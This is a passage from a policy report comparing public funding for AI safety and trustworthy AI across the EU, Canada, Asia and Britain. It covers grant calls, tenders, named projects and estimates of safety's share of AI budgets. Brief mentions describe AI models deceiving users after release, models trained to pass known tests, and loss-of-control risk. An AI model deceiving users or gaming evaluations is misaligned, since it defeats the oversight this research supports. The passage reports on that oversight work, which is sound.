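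| Date | Step | Months since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The topic appears in a draft | 0 |
| June 2025 | Applications open | 12 |
| October 2025 | Applications close | 16 |
| November 2025 | Experts score the proposals | 18 |
| January 2026 | The Commission plans to announce results | 20 |
| June 2026 | Normal time limit for signing grants | 24 |

If the winners started work around the signing deadline, they began a year after applications opened and two years after the draft. The first commercial models that reason at length before answering came out in September 2024, several months after the draft. The topic was general enough to cover them, but a more specific one could easily have become outdated.

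The Commission funded two of the 28 proposals it received. This success rate of 7 per cent is close to the Alignment Project's. Funding requests from the 20 proposals that passed totalled €75.2 million, more than ten times the budget. Both winners scored at least 14.5 out of 15, while seven proposals scored 14 or more. With margins that small, a different group of experts might well have chosen different winners.

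The topic was one of seven in the call, and the experts assessed the call's 500 proposals in less than three weeks. According to Ideal-ist, independent observers found the process fair and well organised. Their main suggestion was that evaluators look more deeply at how teams would carry out their plans.

One of the two winners was almost certainly KnoWare, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF coordinates. SINTEF's *KnoWare* names the same call, and the project's subject closely matches the topic. The project runs from 2026 to 2029 and has 13 partners from nine countries, including the universities of Warwick and Granada and Canada's University of Guelph.

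KnoWare's researchers want to detect a dangerous capability before it fully develops. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50 per cent, the model will complete the whole attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent it will succeed about 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent. A test that counts only complete attacks would show almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden jump, even if the model had improved steadily at each step. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, KnoWare will use methods from psychological testing to detect this gradual progress. It also plans to track how quickly models become too capable for its benchmark to measure, which is sensible because the project won't finish until 2029.

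### What the trustworthy-AI projects study

Most of the EU's trustworthy-AI projects focus less on the most advanced models. Linköping University in Sweden coordinated TAILOR, a research network that ran from 2020 to 2024 with about €12 million from Horizon 2020. Its members combined machine learning with logical reasoning, partly to make AI easier to explain and check, and produced a research roadmap and a handbook on trustworthy AI. ELSA, a network that the German research centre CISPA has led since 2022, works more directly on safety. It studies privacy, human oversight and ways to guarantee robustness, and has published benchmarks on which other teams can compete. Some of these methods could help with advanced models, but neither network focused mainly on the dangers of such models.

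The word "trustworthy" in a title can be misleading. CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI* describes dAIEDGE, which received €10.7 million and ran from September 2023 to August 2026. It worked on "edge" AI, which runs on devices such as cameras and cars instead of in a data centre. Keeping data on the device can protect privacy, but the European Commission (2025) describes the network's purpose as strengthening Europe's edge AI industry and research. Most of its funding would count as capability research under a strict definition.

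In June 2026 HaDEA, the agency that manages these grants, chose six projects for a workshop on robust and trustworthy AI. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (HaDEA, 2026) describes their work on explanation, fairness and reliability, with trials in fields such as recruitment and healthcare. TRUMAN is the most relevant to security because it is developing defences against attacks on AI systems and on the privacy of people whose data those systems use. AIXPERT is building a platform to make different kinds of AI model explainable. TURING is developing generative AI that can simulate turbulence and weather. This AI has to be reliable, but the project's main product is a more capable scientific tool. None of the six projects focuses mainly on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, though a group selected for one workshop may not be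 typical.

Individual topics show a similar emphasis. Ideal-ist (2025) lists a 2021 topic on gender, race and other biases, which concerns fairness. A 2025 topic concerns robustness. Aalborg University lists it as "Robust and trustworthy Generative AI for Robotics and industrial automation", but the May 2024 draft had a topic with the same partners called "GenAI4EU in Robotics and industrial automation". These are probably the same topic, in which case officials added the safety language after the draft. The new title alone doesn't show whether they also changed the research.

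The 2026–27 programme includes a topic on the security, privacy and robustness of AI models, according to EU Funding Assistance. The topic is mainly about cybersecurity but could cover some misuse of advanced AI. HaDEA's *Achieving open strategic autonomy in digital and emerging enabling technologies* (2026) lists a topic on AI agents for practical use in industry, aimed mainly at wider adoption. The Commission is also testing a virtual "European AI Institute" that would link leading laboratories (DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI*). The institute might do safety research, but its purpose is to advance AI science as a whole.

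### The AI Office's safety tender

The AI Office has to judge whether companies are controlling the risks of their models, but it cannot do all the technical work itself, so in 2025 it invited outside organisations to bid for contracts. It employed just over 140 people in 2026, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the contracts' total value as €9.08 million, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Romanian procurement listing from July 2025, put it at €9.33 million.

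The tender has six lots. Five cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. For each, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of risk would be unacceptable, then develops tests to match. For example, they might agree that a model becomes too dangerous once it lets a novice complete a task that normally requires an expert. The contractor could then run an "uplift study", which compares a group of novices using the model with a group working without it. Contractors also brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. The sixth lot pays for software to test AI agents on long tasks.

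FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years and involve three subcontractors. SecureBio already had a contract for similar tests from CAISI in the United States (SecureBio, 2026), so the EU may benefit from experience that the US government helped to fund. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, won work on sociotechnical risks.

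*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an adviser on EU procurement, complained that AI tenders usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but not the subject. The adviser blamed safety organisations for failing to apply and offered them free help. The adviser runs a business in this field, so the post was also publicity for it. FAR.AI's success shows that specialists can win, but a small laboratory without experience of tenders could still find it hard to compete.

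### Why the AI Office uses contracts

As in the United States, grants give researchers more freedom than contracts do. Researchers with a Horizon Europe grant own their results and normally have to make their publications freely available. Under a service contract, the Commission specifies in advance what it wants. Its *Tender Specifications* for a chatbot about EU digital law, for example, state that officials will disregard any alternative to the solution described. A contractor on the safety tender has somewhat more freedom, because the workshops help determine what it will test, but it still has to deliver what the AI Office ordered.

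The tender and the 2025 Horizon topic also differ in secrecy. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". If a company had the questions in advance, it could train its model to pass without making it safer. For the Horizon topic, the Commission asked researchers to share their benchmarks with AI companies, regulators and others. Open benchmarks let other scientists find mistakes and build on the work. Private ones are harder to cheat on, but the public has to trust that they are good. A regulator needs both, and could use open research to develop a method and then keep the actual questions secret.

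Contracts can also be faster than grants. Bids for the safety tender closed on 25 August 2025, and FAR.AI announced just over five months later, on 2 February 2026, that it had been chosen. Horizon Europe normally allows eight months from the deadline to the signing of a grant. The comparison isn't exact, because FAR.AI's contract may have started after the announcement.

The tender's money comes from Digital Europe, a separate programme that mainly helps businesses and public bodies use technology (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025)). For 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026) allocates €84.4 million to grants and €59.2 million to tenders under its AI objective. Most of this money is unrelated to safety, although enforcing the AI Act is one of the programme's aims.

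### Criticisms of the EU's approach

The delay between a topic and its results is a serious weakness in a field that changes as quickly as AI. ARIA planned to start its cybersecurity research in about a quarter of the time the Horizon topic could take from opening to signature. Broad topics reduce the problem because researchers can update their methods after they start, but researchers still can't easily switch to a risk the topic didn't cover. For example, the AI Office included loss of control in its tender, while the 2025 Horizon topic did not name it as a research area.

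EU projects also divide their funding into small shares. If KnoWare received half of its topic's budget, its 13 partners would get an average of about €270,000 each over roughly three years. That might pay for one researcher per partner, who would spend some of their time on meetings and reports. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness has five full-time researchers at one institute, who will probably find it easier to concentrate on a single problem.

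In return, large consortia build knowledge in many countries. This matters more to the EU than to most funders, because the AI Act applies in all 27 member states and few of them have a leading AI company. A group of 13 can also combine expertise in fields such as law, psychology and computer science that no single laboratory has. These are good reasons to fund some large consortia, but weaker reasons to use them for nearly everything, since a small team with an unusual idea may not need partners in nine countries.

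Some researchers may also worry about the close link to regulation. One expected result of the 2025 topic was support for the AI Office in enforcing the AI Act. Scientists who follow the law's categories might neglect dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee, or spend their time on compliance tests instead of making models safer. But the AI Office can now require companies to provide information and access to their models, so a good test that the office uses has a much better chance of affecting what companies do than one that appears only in a journal. *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that investment that builds on the AI Act would give Europe more influence over how the world governs AI.

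The lack of attention to advanced AI is harder to defend. The topic on assessing general-purpose AI received about 5 per cent of the €132 million in its call. The Commission gave more than four times as much, €30 million, to a topic on better learning methods for the same kind of model. CORDIS's *Enhanced Learning Strategies for General Purpose AI* presents the models' limited reasoning and adaptability as problems for researchers to solve. Progress on both could also make the models more dangerous. In February 2026 the Commission went further and launched a competition to train a frontier model in Europe (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

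Twenty assessment proposals passed, so a shortage of good proposals doesn't explain the difference. The Commission could have funded several more of the twenty by moving a small part of the money from the learning topic, which attracted only 22 bids.

European researchers also have limited access to the most advanced systems. In a 2026 action plan on AI and cybersecurity, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission noted that opaque processes led from abroad often determine whether Europeans can use new capabilities. The rules of the 2025 topic excluded organisations established in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. A European laboratory with an American owner, such as Google DeepMind in London, could take part only if the Commission and the national government approved guarantees about its control. These rules protect the EU's strategic interests but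 make it harder to work with the people who build the models.

Horizon Europe's seven-year budget lasts longer than most governments, and a three-year grant lets a team hire researchers with some confidence. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, by comparison, ended after two rounds. Even within a long budget, though, individual activities can lose funding. In October 2025 the Commission cut several parts of Digital Europe and cancelled two strands of work to pay for newer priorities. Horizon Europe's topics also change with each work programme, so a team that wins a safety grant may not find another suitable topic when the money runs out.

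### The research budget after 2027

The EU's next research programme will run from 2028 to 2034 and keep the name Horizon Europe. The Commission proposed about €175 billion for it in July 2025. National governments agreed a partial position in June 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) leaves all the amounts open until governments settle the whole EU budget. Even then, a law of this kind mainly sets general rules and the Commission decides on individual topics later, so researchers may have to wait for the first work programmes to find out how much money AI safety will get.

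Some of the proposed rules could still help. The governments want a balance between predefined topics and "bottom-up" research, in which scientists choose the problem. A team could then study a newly discovered way that AI models deceive their users without waiting for officials to write a topic about it. The Council also wants programme managers at the European Innovation Council, which supports risky new technology, to be able to fund projects in stages and stop those that underperform. DARPA and ARIA take a similar approach, but the innovation council concentrates on technology that could create new markets, and much safety research has no obvious customer.

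The Commission proposed to tie the research programme to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would connect it more closely to industrial policy. The governments have not yet agreed on that part of the text. If the fund's priorities shape the AI topics, research that helps companies sell AI may have an advantage over research on AI's risks. The AI Office will need new money because FAR.AI's three-year contract is due to end around early 2029, more than a year after the current budget runs out.

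## Funding in Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and other countries

Canada runs a national grant programme for AI safety and contributes to Britain's Alignment Project. Together with Germany, it has also promised up to C$300 million to a single laboratory. Singapore, Japan and South Korea fund research mainly through science agencies and state research institutes, and most of it is on trustworthy AI in the broad sense. Canada and these three countries also have AI safety institutes, but the institutes spend much of their money on testing models and writing guidance, so their budgets are a poor guide to how much funding outside researchers can get.

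### Canada's institute and its grants through CIFAR

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute's initial budget as C$50 million over five years. The institute funds projects that researchers propose to CIFAR. It also funds the National Research Council, a federal research organisation, to carry out projects that the government chooses, for example on cybersecurity.

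CIFAR received a little over half of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's C$50 million. The federal grants register lists a C$27 million agreement between CIFAR and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that houses the institute, from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The other C$23 million has to cover the National Research Council's projects and the institute's running costs.

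CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten were "Catalyst" projects, which received C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), about enough to employ one or two junior researchers. The remaining C$1.4 million went to two larger "Solution Networks". One works on AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects worse than others, and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*).

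CIFAR wanted researchers in the social sciences and humanities to lead the projects in its second Catalyst round (CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025)). It offered academics at Canadian universities up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Applications closed in mid-November 2025, and CIFAR announced eight winners in late March 2026. They share just over C$1 million, so most of them probably received close to the maximum.

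*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes all eight projects. In one, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will study whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when people talk to it repeatedly. They will survey a representative sample of voters several times and compare those who keep returning to the same chatbot with those who have a single conversation. They will also test whether a chatbot persuades people more when it uses what it learned about them earlier. This should show whether familiarity or tailored arguments do more to change people's minds.

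Another team, which includes Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo, is looking for fair ways to let communities decide how an AI model should behave. One option is quadratic voting, in which everyone gets the same number of credits and casting v votes on a question costs v² credits. A person with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one question, or five votes on each of four. A minority that cares a great deal about how chatbots discuss suicide, for instance, could outvote a larger group that hardly cares. The method is vulnerable to fake accounts, because twenty votes cost 400 credits from one account but only 200 if split evenly between two. The team is studying how to resist manipulation of this general kind.

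Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is examining whether a chatbot's apparent empathy leads patients and doctors to trust it too much. He will use signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to accept advice. The usual measure of that ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of good advice accepted, F is the share of bad advice accepted, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If patients accepted 80 per cent of good advice and 30 per cent of bad advice from a neutral chatbot, but 90 and 60 per cent from a warm one, d′ would fall from about 1.37 to 1.03. They would trust the warm chatbot more but be worse at telling its good advice from its bad.

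These choices follow an early decision to concentrate at first on known and emerging risks, not on the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The programme's remit includes loss of human control, but a good part of what CIFAR has funded would not count as research on severe harm.

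CIFAR has also awarded the money slowly. By the end of March 2026 it had announced 24 projects worth about C$4.4 million in total, including Canada's share of the Alignment Project. That is 16 per cent of the C$27 million, and almost a third of the agreement's term had passed. New programmes often start slowly, and some of the money presumably pays for training, events and staff. Still, CIFAR will have to award more or larger grants to spend the full amount by 2029.

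In June 2026 the government announced a second C$50 million for the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists it as an investment to expand the institute's work on tracking risks, technical research and evaluating models. The strategy does not divide the money between these activities, so it is unclear how much outside researchers will get. Ministers also promised to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI work, partly to build up the country's assurance industry.

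### What Canada gets from the Alignment Project

The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million to the Alignment Project. This money supports four Canadian projects, which cost C$660,000 in their first year. Extending all four for a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so Canada's contribution can pay for only two extensions unless another partner helps.

Bei Jiang's project studies rare failures, and the others address different parts of alignment. According to Brooks, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto will use game theory to look for safety guarantees that hold when several AI agents work together. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying models that develop bad behaviour after release, such as deceiving users. He wants to know whether retraining on a few examples can reliably correct them, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.

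Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, will train models on simulated data from particle physics. Because he will set the hidden factors that produce the data, he can check whether a model has discovered them or has only learned superficial patterns. This is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody knows exactly which hidden factors produced it.

Canada and Britain renewed a separate partnership on AI security in October 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two countries will share information about advanced models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The agreement may help the two institutes, but it includes no research fund to which university researchers could apply.

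### The C$300 million for LawZero

Canada's largest commitment to AI safety is to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montreal. On 16 September 2026, the Canadian government promised it C$150 million and Germany promised €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Canada's share is more than five times the funding for CIFAR's entire research programme. LawZero (2026) describes the total as "up to" C$300 million, so it should be counted as announced but not yet spent.

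LawZero will use the funding to hire more scientists, open an office in Berlin and expand its computing capacity in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026)). Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm.

Canada appears to have chosen LawZero directly, without a competition. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported in February 2026 that the government had already signed a letter of intent, although LawZero could not say how much it was asking for. A direct award can support the large team and extensive computing that Scientist AI needs for several years, which a hundred grants of C$100,000 to separate professors could not. But if the approach fails, most of Canada's safety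 money will have gone into one unsuccessful idea. An open call would at least have shown ministers what other laboratories could do with a similar sum.

The award also complicates LawZero's independence. It chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government and market pressure. It started with about US$30 million from donors, and two governments could soon provide several times as much. Both have aims beyond safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the investment as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity", meaning AI that Canada controls. *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) describes AI sovereignty as a focus of his trip to Berlin that autumn. A safer AI system that only foreign companies could afford to run would serve that aim poorly, so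 the governments may press LawZero to produce something Canadian and German companies can sell.

General support for AI research also helps Canadian safety researchers. The June strategy includes about 70 more research appointments under the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme (McLauchlan, 2026, in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The programme isn't specifically about safety, but three of the four Canadian winners in the Alignment Project hold these chairs.

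### Singapore

Singapore launched its Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. The money came from the National Research Foundation, which finances much of the country's research, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital industry. Much of the centre's early work was on privacy, including federated learning, which lets hospitals, for example, train a model together without sharing patient records.

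In May 2024 the government made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute, responsible for testing AI models and researching safer ways to design them. The centre has held competitive calls for outside researchers, but the S$50 million also covers its own research and staff, so other universities could get only part of it.

The National Research Foundation also funds AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore. The programme funds AI research and training on many subjects, including safety. One of its safety projects was the Trusted Media Challenge, a five-month competition to detect fake videos, with prizes of up to US$500,000. The organisers built a dataset of 2,563 real videos and 4,380 fake ones, some with altered pictures and others with altered sound.

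A prize differs from a grant because the funder judges a finished product instead of a plan. This makes the choice more objective, but losing teams bear their own costs. Prizes suit problems with a clear measure of success. Organisers can count how many fake videos a program detects, but would struggle to write a similar test for whether a new theory of alignment is correct.

In January 2026, Singapore promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. The priorities include responsible AI and models that use less energy and computing power.

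### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 as part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. It produces guidance on evaluating AI and coordinates the work of several ministries. Researchers seeking grants usually apply to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) instead.

JST's CREST scheme gives teams of researchers roughly 150 million to 500 million yen each over up to five and a half years. The education and science ministry sets a broad objective, then JST creates a research area to meet it and appoints a senior scientist as supervisor. The supervisor selects the teams with the help of expert advisers and oversees them until their projects end. This combines peer review with some of the programme director model, since one person is responsible for all the projects in an area.

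In 2020 the Japan Science and Technology Agency opened a research area on trustworthy AI under its CREST funding program. One team, led by Isao Echizen of the National Institute of Informatics, has developed ways to detect fake images, video and speech and limit their spread. Kentaro Inui's team at Tohoku University worked on AI that can explain its conclusions in ordinary language. A companion program, PRESTO, gives individual researchers about 30 million to 40 million yen over three and a half years, which suits researchers starting a career in the field.

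In a project on "engineerable AI" under another JST programme, Fuyuki Ishikawa and his colleagues look for methods that repair a particular fault in an AI system while leaving the rest of its behaviour largely unchanged. For example, if a car's vision system often fails to notice cyclists at night, retraining it on more pictures of cyclists might fix that fault but make it worse at recognising pedestrians, and the manufacturer would have to test everything again.

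The ministry also funds research through state institutes. In 2024 the National Institute of Informatics opened a centre for large language models with government money intended to make such models more transparent and reliable. The centre trains Japanese models and releases them openly, so researchers can inspect the models and their training data much more fully than they can with a commercial product. Its budget pays for capability research as well as safety research.

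### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry funds much of its computing research through the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP). In 2021 the ministry announced a strategy for trustworthy AI, with 29.5 billion won for research from 2022 to 2026, or just under 6 billion won a year. The ministry wanted AI systems that can explain their decisions, treat people fairly and withstand attacks or unusual inputs. For programmes like this, officials and expert advisers normally define the topics, and research groups compete for funding on each one.

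At KAIST, a science university, Jaesik Choi's group received IITP funding to develop explanations that suit different users. A doctor and a patient may both ask why an AI system detected a tumour, but they need different answers. The group also studies how to check explanations, because an explanation can be convincing but unrelated to how the system reached its decision. Steven Euijong Whang, also at KAIST, works on models that keep learning from new data. If most of the new data comes from young people, such a model can become less accurate for older people even as its average accuracy improves.

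The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. It evaluates models, studies policy and does technical research. Placing it in ETRI gave it experienced engineers and administrators from the start. But ETRI also develops AI for Korean industry, so one organisation both promotes the technology and examines its dangers.

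### Australia, India, France and China

Several other governments have published budgets for safety or trustworthy AI, but the money goes to different kinds of recipient.

| Country | Programme | Stated budget | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, from 2026 | A$29.9 million | The institute itself |
| India | Safe and Trusted AI, part of the IndiaAI Mission | 204.6 million rupees | Universities, companies and non-profits |
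| France | Confiance.ai, 2021–24 | €45 million | A consortium of companies and research institutes |
| China | Explainable and generalisable AI, from 2022 | Up to about 800,000 yuan for a small project and 3 million for a large one | University and institute researchers |

India chose 13 projects in its first two rounds. If they shared the whole budget, each would receive less than 16 million rupees on average, or around US$180,000. One project develops machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance after someone withdraws consent. Another tests whether language models that advise farmers give worse answers to women than to men.

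The French programme brought together large companies, such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, that wanted to use AI in products and factories where mistakes are expensive. They worked on problems such as how to trust a system that inspects welds on car parts. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, announced in 2025, coordinates existing public bodies and is not a major source of grants.

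China's grants come from the National Natural Science Foundation, its main funder of basic research. The programme aims to explain how AI models work, which can help researchers find dangerous behaviour. It also aims to make AI more general, so much of it is capability research.

### Specialising in a language or a sector

Smaller countries can study failures that the leading AI companies are likely to overlook. A developer in California has strong reasons to make its chatbot safe in English but fewer to check how it responds to a question about suicide in Malay. Local researchers also know which insults, scams and political rumours matter in their country.

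Japan provides some of the best evidence that government funding for AI safety research works. Researchers at the National Institute of Informatics and their partners wrote 1,800 sensitive questions in Japanese about Japanese society, with reference answers, instead of translating an English set. Further training a Japanese model on this material made its answers safer without making them less useful in general. The measured improvement came from a fairly small dataset, but it applies to the model's answers, not to what an AI agent might do by itself.

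Specialising by sector seems to work best where a country has companies that will use the results. France's aircraft and car makers supplied real problems to study and could apply the methods to their own products. The drawback is that the research follows the companies' needs. A consortium that wants to certify an AI system for inspecting welds has little reason to study how an AI system might deceive its developers.

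### Sharing the cost of tests

Governments can also divide the work of testing models. In an exercise whose results were published in 2025, Singapore's institute led participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, South Korea, France, Kenya, Britain and the EU in testing two openly available models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects, including privacy and violent crime. Both AI systems and people judged the models' answers.

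The exercise showed that a model's safeguards can be stronger in one language than in another, and that the AI judges were more reliable in some languages than in others. A country making the same comparison alone would have needed to hire speakers of all ten languages. Countries can therefore learn some things more efficiently by testing together than by funding separate tests.

Dividing the prompts by language and subject makes the results less precise. If the participants spread the 6,000 prompts evenly across ten languages and five subjects, each combination had only 120. With a true failure rate of 10 per cent, the measured rate would typically be within about five percentage points of that. Small differences between languages could therefore be due to chance. The exercise also provides better evidence that governments can find weaknesses together than that AI companies will correct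 them.

### Joining a foreign fund or running one's own

Joining another country's fund reduces administrative costs. If a government needs C$300,000 to write a call, attract applicants and pay reviewers, that is 30 per cent of a C$1 million fund but about 1 per cent of a C$27 million fund. Through the Alignment Project, Canada's four teams also gained access to computing and to AISI's experts, which would have been hard to arrange for so few grants.

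Canada reserved its contribution to the Alignment Project for domestic research, which avoided the usual political objection to spending public money abroad through a pooled fund. But this loses part of the benefit of pooling, because the money can't go to a better proposal from another country. Australia also joined the project, so its new institute didn't have to build a grant programme while hiring its first staff.

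The main disadvantage is dependence on the host. When Britain decided that it was unlikely to run another round of the Alignment Project in 2026, Canadian researchers could still apply to CIFAR for other safety grants, but a country that had relied entirely on the project would have had nothing to offer its researchers. The host also decides which topics to fund. CIFAR's programme has funded work on Indigenous communities' control of AI and on misinformation in English and French, which a British alignment fund would have been less likely to support.

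Joining the Alignment Project probably works best for countries that already have strong researchers. Most countries whose institutions applied won no grants. Canada succeeded partly because it had spent years attracting AI scientists through its chairs programme. A country with few such researchers might gain more from running its own small grants, even with higher overheads, because the grants would give doctoral students and young academics the experience they need to compete abroad.

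## How much governments spend on AI safety compared with AI in general

People who think governments neglect AI safety often cite the safety share, which is a country's public funding for AI safety divided by all its public funding for AI. Both amounts have to cover the same period and the same stage of payment, and the total has to include the safety funding. Governments rarely publish figures that meet these conditions, so safety shares are estimates that depend on a few choices.

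Suppose a government announces £1,000 million for AI, including £600 million for computers, £20 million for research on preventing serious harm, and £60 million for other research on trustworthy AI, such as fairness and explanation. The safety share is 2 per cent if it counts only research on preventing serious harm, and 8 per cent if it counts both kinds. Leaving the computers out of the total raises the 8 per cent to 20 per cent. Suppose also that after two years the government has paid for all the computers but spent only £100 million of the rest, including £5 million on preventing serious harm. That research then makes up 0.7 per cent of the money spent so far, compared with 2 per cent of the money announced. Such a difference is likely in practice, because a government pays for a computer when it arrives but pays for a research grant over several years.

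### The main programmes

The table lists the largest or best-documented public programmes for AI safety and trustworthy AI.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Who pays | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Projects of up to about two years | UK and other governments, charities, companies | 60 projects funded, new round unlikely in 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024–27 | UK, through ARIA | Running, now focused on cybersecurity |
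| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Rounds in 2023 and 2024 | US, through NSF, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy | Closed, some grants run until late 2027 |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project, no published total | From 2026 | US, through DARPA and NSF | First round closed, no winners listed |
| Horizon Europe topic on assessing general-purpose AI | €7 million | About 2026–29 | EU | Two projects funded |
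| AI Office safety tender | About €9 million | About three years from 2026 | EU | Contractors chosen for at least two of six lots |
| CIFAR's safety programme | C$27 million | 2024–29 | Canada | C$4.4 million awarded by March 2026 |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million | From 2026 | Canada and Germany | Announced |
| Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Singapore | Now the country's AI safety institute |
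| Trustworthy AI strategy | 29.5 billion won | 2022–26 | South Korea | In its final year |

Adding up these amounts would give a meaningless total because some are only promised, the Singaporean budget also pays for an institute's own staff, and the Korean budget covers a much broader subject than the Alignment Project.

### Britain: between 1 and 20 per cent

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, more than to any other single area, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. British taxpayers provided less than £21.4 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, because OpenAI gave £5.6 million and other companies, charities and foreign governments also contributed. The full £27 million equals 1.7 per cent of UKRI's AI commitment, so the taxpayer-funded part equals less than that.

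The project is also mostly outside UKRI's budget, so the total has to include its money. That makes the share over the four years £21.4 million out of £1,621.4 million, or 1.3 per cent, assuming Britain funds no more alignment grants before 2030. If researchers spend the money over two years, the share for those two years is about 2.6 per cent, since UKRI's budget averages £400 million a year. The higher figure describes the rate at which Britain is paying for this research now.

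ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme should count too. It began almost two years earlier than UKRI's period and ends more than two years earlier. If ARIA spends the money evenly, about £29 million falls within UKRI's period, and the four-year share rises to 3 per cent.

The share is much larger if the AI Security Institute's whole budget counts as safety research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists £240 million for the institute in research budgets that run to 2029/30. Counting this in place of the Alignment Project's funding, to avoid counting any money twice, gives a share of 14 per cent. In October, HM Treasury promised an extra £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which would raise the share to almost 20 per cent if the institute received it all by 2030.

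The lower figures are a better guide to what a university researcher can apply for, because much of the institute's budget pays for its own staff to test models. The higher figures better indicate how much the government cares about safety. Both 1 per cent and 20 per cent can therefore be arithmetically correct figures for safety's share of government AI spending.

None of these estimates uses a complete total for AI spending. UKRI funds more AI projects from its other budgets, and counting them would make the safety share smaller. The £1.6 billion must include some safety research in the broad sense, because "responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of the strategy's six priorities, but UKRI has not given a budget for each priority. Part of the £1.6 billion is for work that UKRI does on behalf of the science department, whose plans may change.

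UKRI expects to help deliver up to £250 million of cloud computing for researchers and a £36 million supercomputer upgrade at Cambridge, but does not make clear whether the £1.6 billion includes them. If it does, removing them would raise the 3 per cent estimate to 3.7 per cent.

Announcements can also make spending look more certain than it is. UKRI plans to put up to £60 million into two new laboratories for AI research, about the same as ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. UKRI said at the launch that it would initially give each laboratory around £8 million, or about £16 million in total, with the rest depending on an assessment in autumn 2026.

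The share of the October package that counts as AI safety spending depends heavily on how the items are labelled. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and got £621 million, with two-thirds for security. But most of the security money pays for using AI against hackers and diseases, not for making AI itself safer. The AI Security Institute's part is 19 per cent of the package. These percentages are rough because the items cover different periods.

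Company contributions can also inflate the numbers. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a laboratory with "up to £300mn" in backing, but only £100 million of that is government money. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the rest in credits and other support.

### Canada: 2 per cent or 12 per cent

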